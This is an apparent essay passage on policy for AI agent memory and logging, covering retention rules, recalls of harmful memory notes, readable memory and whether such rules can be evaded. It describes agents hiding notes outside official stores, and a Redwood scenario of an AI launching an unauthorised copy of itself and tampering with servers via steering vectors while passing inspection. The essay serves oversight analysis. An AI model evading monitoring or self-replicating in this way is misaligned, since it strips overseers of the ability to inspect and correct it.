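Monitoring AI agents conflicts with privacy much less inside an AI company than outside it. When Anthropic logs what its own agents do to its code, it records the work of employees and machines, and few customers lose any privacy. A strict logging rule would therefore be easier to justify for internal agents than for chatbots. It would also cover some of the agents best placed to interfere with future models.

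A company has to choose how long to keep customer data that might reveal misuse. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had completed an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards. A law could set different retention periods for flagged and unflagged conversations and make the company justify each.

Recalls are harder when users hold their agents' memory stores. Suppose a developer discovers that a certain kind of note makes its agents threaten people. If the developer holds the stores, it can search them all and remove the notes in a day, but otherwise it can only publish a warning. The users' software could then search for matching notes and ask each owner what to do. Some owners would ignore the request, just as some people don't install updates to downloaded weights. The developer could still train its next model to disregard such notes, which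 would protect everyone who used that model.

Competition is the usual argument against one company acting alone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay highly capable models until it can make a strong argument that they are safe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead in building them.

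Memory limits have the same problem, since customers may prefer an assistant that remembers more. But a rule requiring readable memory would put few consumer assistants at a disadvantage today, because they already keep much of their memory as text. Redwood Research warns that readable memory may become uncompetitive. If so, governments would find the rule much easier to pass before companies build products around memory that people can't read.

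### Are the rules too easy to evade?

The main argument for these rules is that they rely on ordinary practices. Companies already sell agents with separate stores, editable memories, logs and deletion schedules, and an inspector can check most of these without understanding how the model works. The rules can also apply to models already in use, whereas lessons about training can only be applied to the next model. They would be useful even if AI systems never developed goals of their own, because the same records help people find false account numbers and unfair notes.

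A sceptic would reply that inspectors can only check the memory stores they know about. Agents can leave notes outside their official stores, as Das's did when they lost their memory tool, and a more capable agent might not need notes at all. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which an AI starts an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company and tampers with the servers that run other instances. It could add steering vectors, which are numbers that shift a model's internal activity and so change its behaviour. Every memory store would still pass inspection, even though the agents were pursuing a different goal.

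How serious this objection is depends on who is trying to evade the rule. A large developer has staff who might report violations, customers who can run tests, and a business to lose, so a rule that defines memory by its effects would probably constrain it fairly well. Someone running downloaded weights at home can ignore the rule without any inspector knowing, and hosting conditions don't help in that case either. A customer as powerful as the Pentagon can also look for a supplier that won't impose such conditions.

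An AI system that deliberately evades the rules is the hardest case. Memory rules make it leave its notes in less convenient places, which gives monitors more chances to notice, but the rules can't contain an agent that can take over the servers. Containing such an agent takes security that would also stop a skilled human intruder. A government could start now by requiring large developers to log their internal agents' work, declare every place where those agents can write, and let an outside evaluator test the agents after a reset. Anthropic already plans to log its internal agents' work.
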